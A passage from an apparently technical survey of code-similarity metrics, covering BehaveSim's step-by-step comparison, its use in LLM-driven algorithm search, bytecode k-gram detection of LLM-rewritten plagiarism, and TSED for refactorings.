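| | BLEU | AST similarity | CodeBLEU | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Type 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Type 3 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Type 4 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Code-similarity metrics can score two different algorithms as more alike than two versions of the same algorithm. Breadth-first search visits a tree level by level, while depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next. In Python, the two programs can differ by a single call. Breadth-first search uses `pop(0)` to take the next node from the front of a list, and depth-first search uses `pop()` to take it from the end. Zhang and Lu report that existing metrics score these two programs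 as very similar, but score a recursive version of depth-first search as completely different from the version with a loop.

Another pair of programs builds a route for a travelling salesman. One uses `argmin()` to choose the nearest unvisited city, and the other uses `argmax()` to choose the farthest. Their AST similarity and data-flow similarity are both 1.0 because neither metric compares function names. Changing the weights of the two metrics therefore could not separate these programs.

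The paper reports a CodeBLEU of 0.91 for Type 3, which seems too high given its other scores. With a BLEU of 0.42 and an AST similarity of 0.76, CodeBLEU could be at most 0.80 with equal weights, or 0.85 with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, even if the other two components were perfect. Zhang and Lu don't state their weights, and their AST similarity may differ from CodeBLEU's AST match, so anyone using these figures should check the settings first. It is also odd that CrystalBLEU's scores are higher than BLEU's for all four types, since deleting common n-grams would normally lower the score of a pair with different text.

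Zhang and Lu conclude that existing metrics "consistently fail" to distinguish between ways of solving a problem, but their scores for individual pairs only partly support this. Given a random Type 3 pair and a random Type 4 pair, CodeBLEU scores the Type 3 pair higher 97% of the time, and BLEU and AST similarity do so nearly 90% of the time. When a Type 3 pair is compared with a Type 1 or Type 2 pair, where the text is similar but the steps differ, CodeBLEU ranks the two correctly only a third of the time, and the other metrics almost never do. So the scores can help to sort programs whose text differs a lot, but they fail when a small edit changes the algorithm. These results come from only 30 pairs, and 14 of the 18 Type 4 pairs compare sorting algorithms.

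### How BehaveSim compares steps

BehaveSim runs both programs on the same problem from the same starting point and records the solution after each step. For a sorting algorithm this is the partly sorted list, and for a route it is the list of cities visited so far. It then aligns the two sequences with *dynamic time warping*, which lets a step in one sequence match several steps in the other, so that programs can do the same things at different speeds. If X and Y are the sequences and DTW is the smallest total distance over all alignments, the similarity is

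$$1-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(X,Y)}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

averaged over several problems and starting points. Distances between numbers are ordinary distances divided by the largest possible one. For orderings such as routes, the distance is an edit distance, scaled in the same way.

For example, R adds the list [1, 2, 3] from the front, giving running totals of 0, 1, 3 and 6. A version that starts from the back gives 0, 3, 5 and 6. The best alignment matches R's 1 with the other version's 0, 3 with 3, and R's 6 with the other version's 5, for a total distance of 2. If 6 is the largest possible distance, the similarity is 1 − (2/6)/4, or 0.92. V1 has the same totals as R and scores 1.

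V4 also has the same running totals, because its only mistake is to return the wrong variable. Comparing running totals alone would therefore also give it a score of 1. Zhang and Lu exclude pairs with the same steps but different results as infeasible, though V4 comes close to such a case.

BehaveSim gave all six Type 3 pairs a score of 1 and no other pair more than 0.90. But it can be oversensitive. It gave 0.32 to two versions of matrix multiplication that differ only in loop order, a lower score than it gave 13 of the 14 pairs of different sorting algorithms. Jangra and Muresan doubt that changing the loop order makes a different algorithm. BehaveSim's scores also depend on how many steps are recorded. In the coarsest setting that Zhang and Lu tried, the average for Type 4 rose from 0.46 to 0.74.

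### What it did for two search methods

Zhang and Lu added BehaveSim to two search methods that use a language model to write new algorithms. The first, FunSearch, keeps its programs in separate groups called islands. A new program normally joins its parent's island, but in the modified version it joins the island whose programs run through steps most like its own. The second, EoH, normally favours programs by performance alone, but the modified version also favours those that differ from the best program found so far.

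They ran each version three times on three problems. The table shows the best algorithm's result, averaged over the runs:

| | Admissible sets, gap to best known | Travelling salesman, gap to best known | Circle packing, sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 5.84% | 25.22% | 2.626 |
| FunSearch with BehaveSim | 5.24% | 17.37% | 2.629 |
| EoH | 5.99% | 18.86% | 2.572 |
| EoH with BehaveSim | 5.33% | 16.55% | 2.626 |

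Smaller gaps and larger sums of radii are better. All six averages improved, but only FunSearch's gain on the travelling salesman problem is large compared with the variation between runs. The modified FunSearch also mixed programs from different islands and grouped its first 100 programs before the search began. Further tests on admissible sets showed that both changes mattered. Zhang and Lu didn't test whether a similarity score that needs less computation would have worked as well in the same system, so the gains are stronger evidence for making the search more diverse than for using BehaveSim in particular.

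BehaveSim also helped in examining the results. In a sample of 30 route-building programs, it grouped two whose code looked quite different but which both went to the nearest unvisited city in practice. One was supposed to consider future moves, but a bug set that part of its calculation to zero. The other gave so much weight to distance that nothing else affected its choices.

The method works only for algorithms that improve or extend a solution step by step. It can't handle a program that produces its answer in one step, such as by applying a formula. It also has nothing to record in V2, because the additions happen inside `sum`. Jangra and Muresan found the method unsuitable for their contest problems for this reason. Someone also has to decide what counts as a partial solution for each new task, and programs that make random choices need either a fixed random seed or many runs.

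Comparing source code with a neural network is less exact but works for any program. On the same 30 pairs, the average scores from Jangra and Muresan's network were 0.87 for Type 3 and 0.65 for Type 4. Before they trained it on the judges' ratings, the averages were 0.97 and 0.89.

### Recognising rewritten copies

A plagiarist can ask a language model to rewrite a program so that it looks different but does the same thing. Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, tested whether such copies are still recognisable. They had three models each rewrite 352 Java files from open-source projects. They compiled the originals and the copies and compared the resulting instructions for Java's virtual machine, which can be done without access to the plagiarist's source code.

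For each file they listed the different runs of k consecutive instructions, for k from 1 to 6. The best measure was the *Dice index*, which compares two sets A and B:

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Two files with 40 and 60 distinct runs of instructions, 30 of them shared, would have a Dice index of 0.6. Fedorov and colleagues compared every original with its rewritten copies and with an equal number of unrelated files from other projects. They took the harmonic mean of the share of copies detected and the share of unrelated files correctly rejected, which is high only if both shares are high. Across runs of two or more instructions, this mean averaged 0.946 for the Dice index and 0.276 for edit distance. Runs of two instructions worked best overall, followed closely by runs of three.

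They suggest that edit distance did badly because the models rearranged the code. Rearranging changes the order of the instructions but leaves many short runs intact, and the Dice index ignores where those runs occur. Their decision rule probably made the difference look larger. It counts a pair as a copy only if the similarity is above a threshold, which must itself be above 0.5. If every copy had an edit similarity of 0.4 and every unrelated file had 0.1, edit distance would separate the two groups perfectly, but the rule wouldn't detect any of the copies.

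The scores for the successful measures are also somewhat inflated, because Fedorov and colleagues chose the best threshold for each measure on the same files they used to evaluate it. They also excluded between 10 and 54 copies per model that didn't compile. Copies by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to recognise, with an average of 0.86 against 0.93 for the other two models.

These metrics work better for detecting copies than for judging correctness because the two tasks require different distinctions. A plagiarism detector has to distinguish a rewritten copy, which keeps many short sequences from the original, from an unrelated program, while a correctness test often has to distinguish a working program from a nearly identical broken one. V3 returns the wrong sum, but a plagiarism detector should still give it a high score because it is obviously derived from R. Compilation also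 removes the effect of renaming, since a Java version of V1 would compile to the same instructions as a Java version of R. The metrics do much worse when the copying is less direct, as with the memorised functions that BLEU missed.

### How far a refactoring goes

The old version of a program is a natural reference for a refactoring, but the new version isn't supposed to match it. The score should instead reflect how much the code changed. AST match is unsuitable for this because it depends heavily on where the change is. Moving R's whole body into a helper function scored 0.92, but moving only the addition scored 0.42.

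TSED scores the two refactorings more evenly. If every edit has the same weight, the first takes 10 insertions and the larger tree has 32 nodes, so the score is 1 − 10/32, or 0.69. The second takes 13 edits and the larger tree has 34 nodes, for a score of 0.62. Both refactorings add a short function, so similar scores make sense. However, renaming doesn't affect the TSED score, even though it may be the whole point of a refactoring. TSED also counts a moved block of code as a deletion and an insertion. The old and new versions must also pass the same tests.

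### Which measure for which question

| Question | Suitable measure | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model keep writing nearly the same code? | JPlag similarity, with the number of groups as well as the average | Counts one algorithm written in several ways as diverse |
| How many algorithms do the samples contain? | Groups formed by a language-model judge, with DA@K or EA | Even people often disagree about what counts as the same algorithm |
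| Is the structure stable from run to run? | Jensen–Shannon similarity of small subtrees | Scores are high even for quite different programs, and a repeated mistake looks stable |
| Has a search found a new algorithm? | BehaveSim | Needs step-by-step solutions, and can treat a new loop order as a new algorithm |
| Is this program a rewritten copy? | Dice index on runs of two or three compiled instructions | Tested only against unrelated programs, not independent solutions to the same task |
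| How much did a refactoring change? | TSED, plus tests that both versions must pass | Ignores new names and overstates the effect of moving code |
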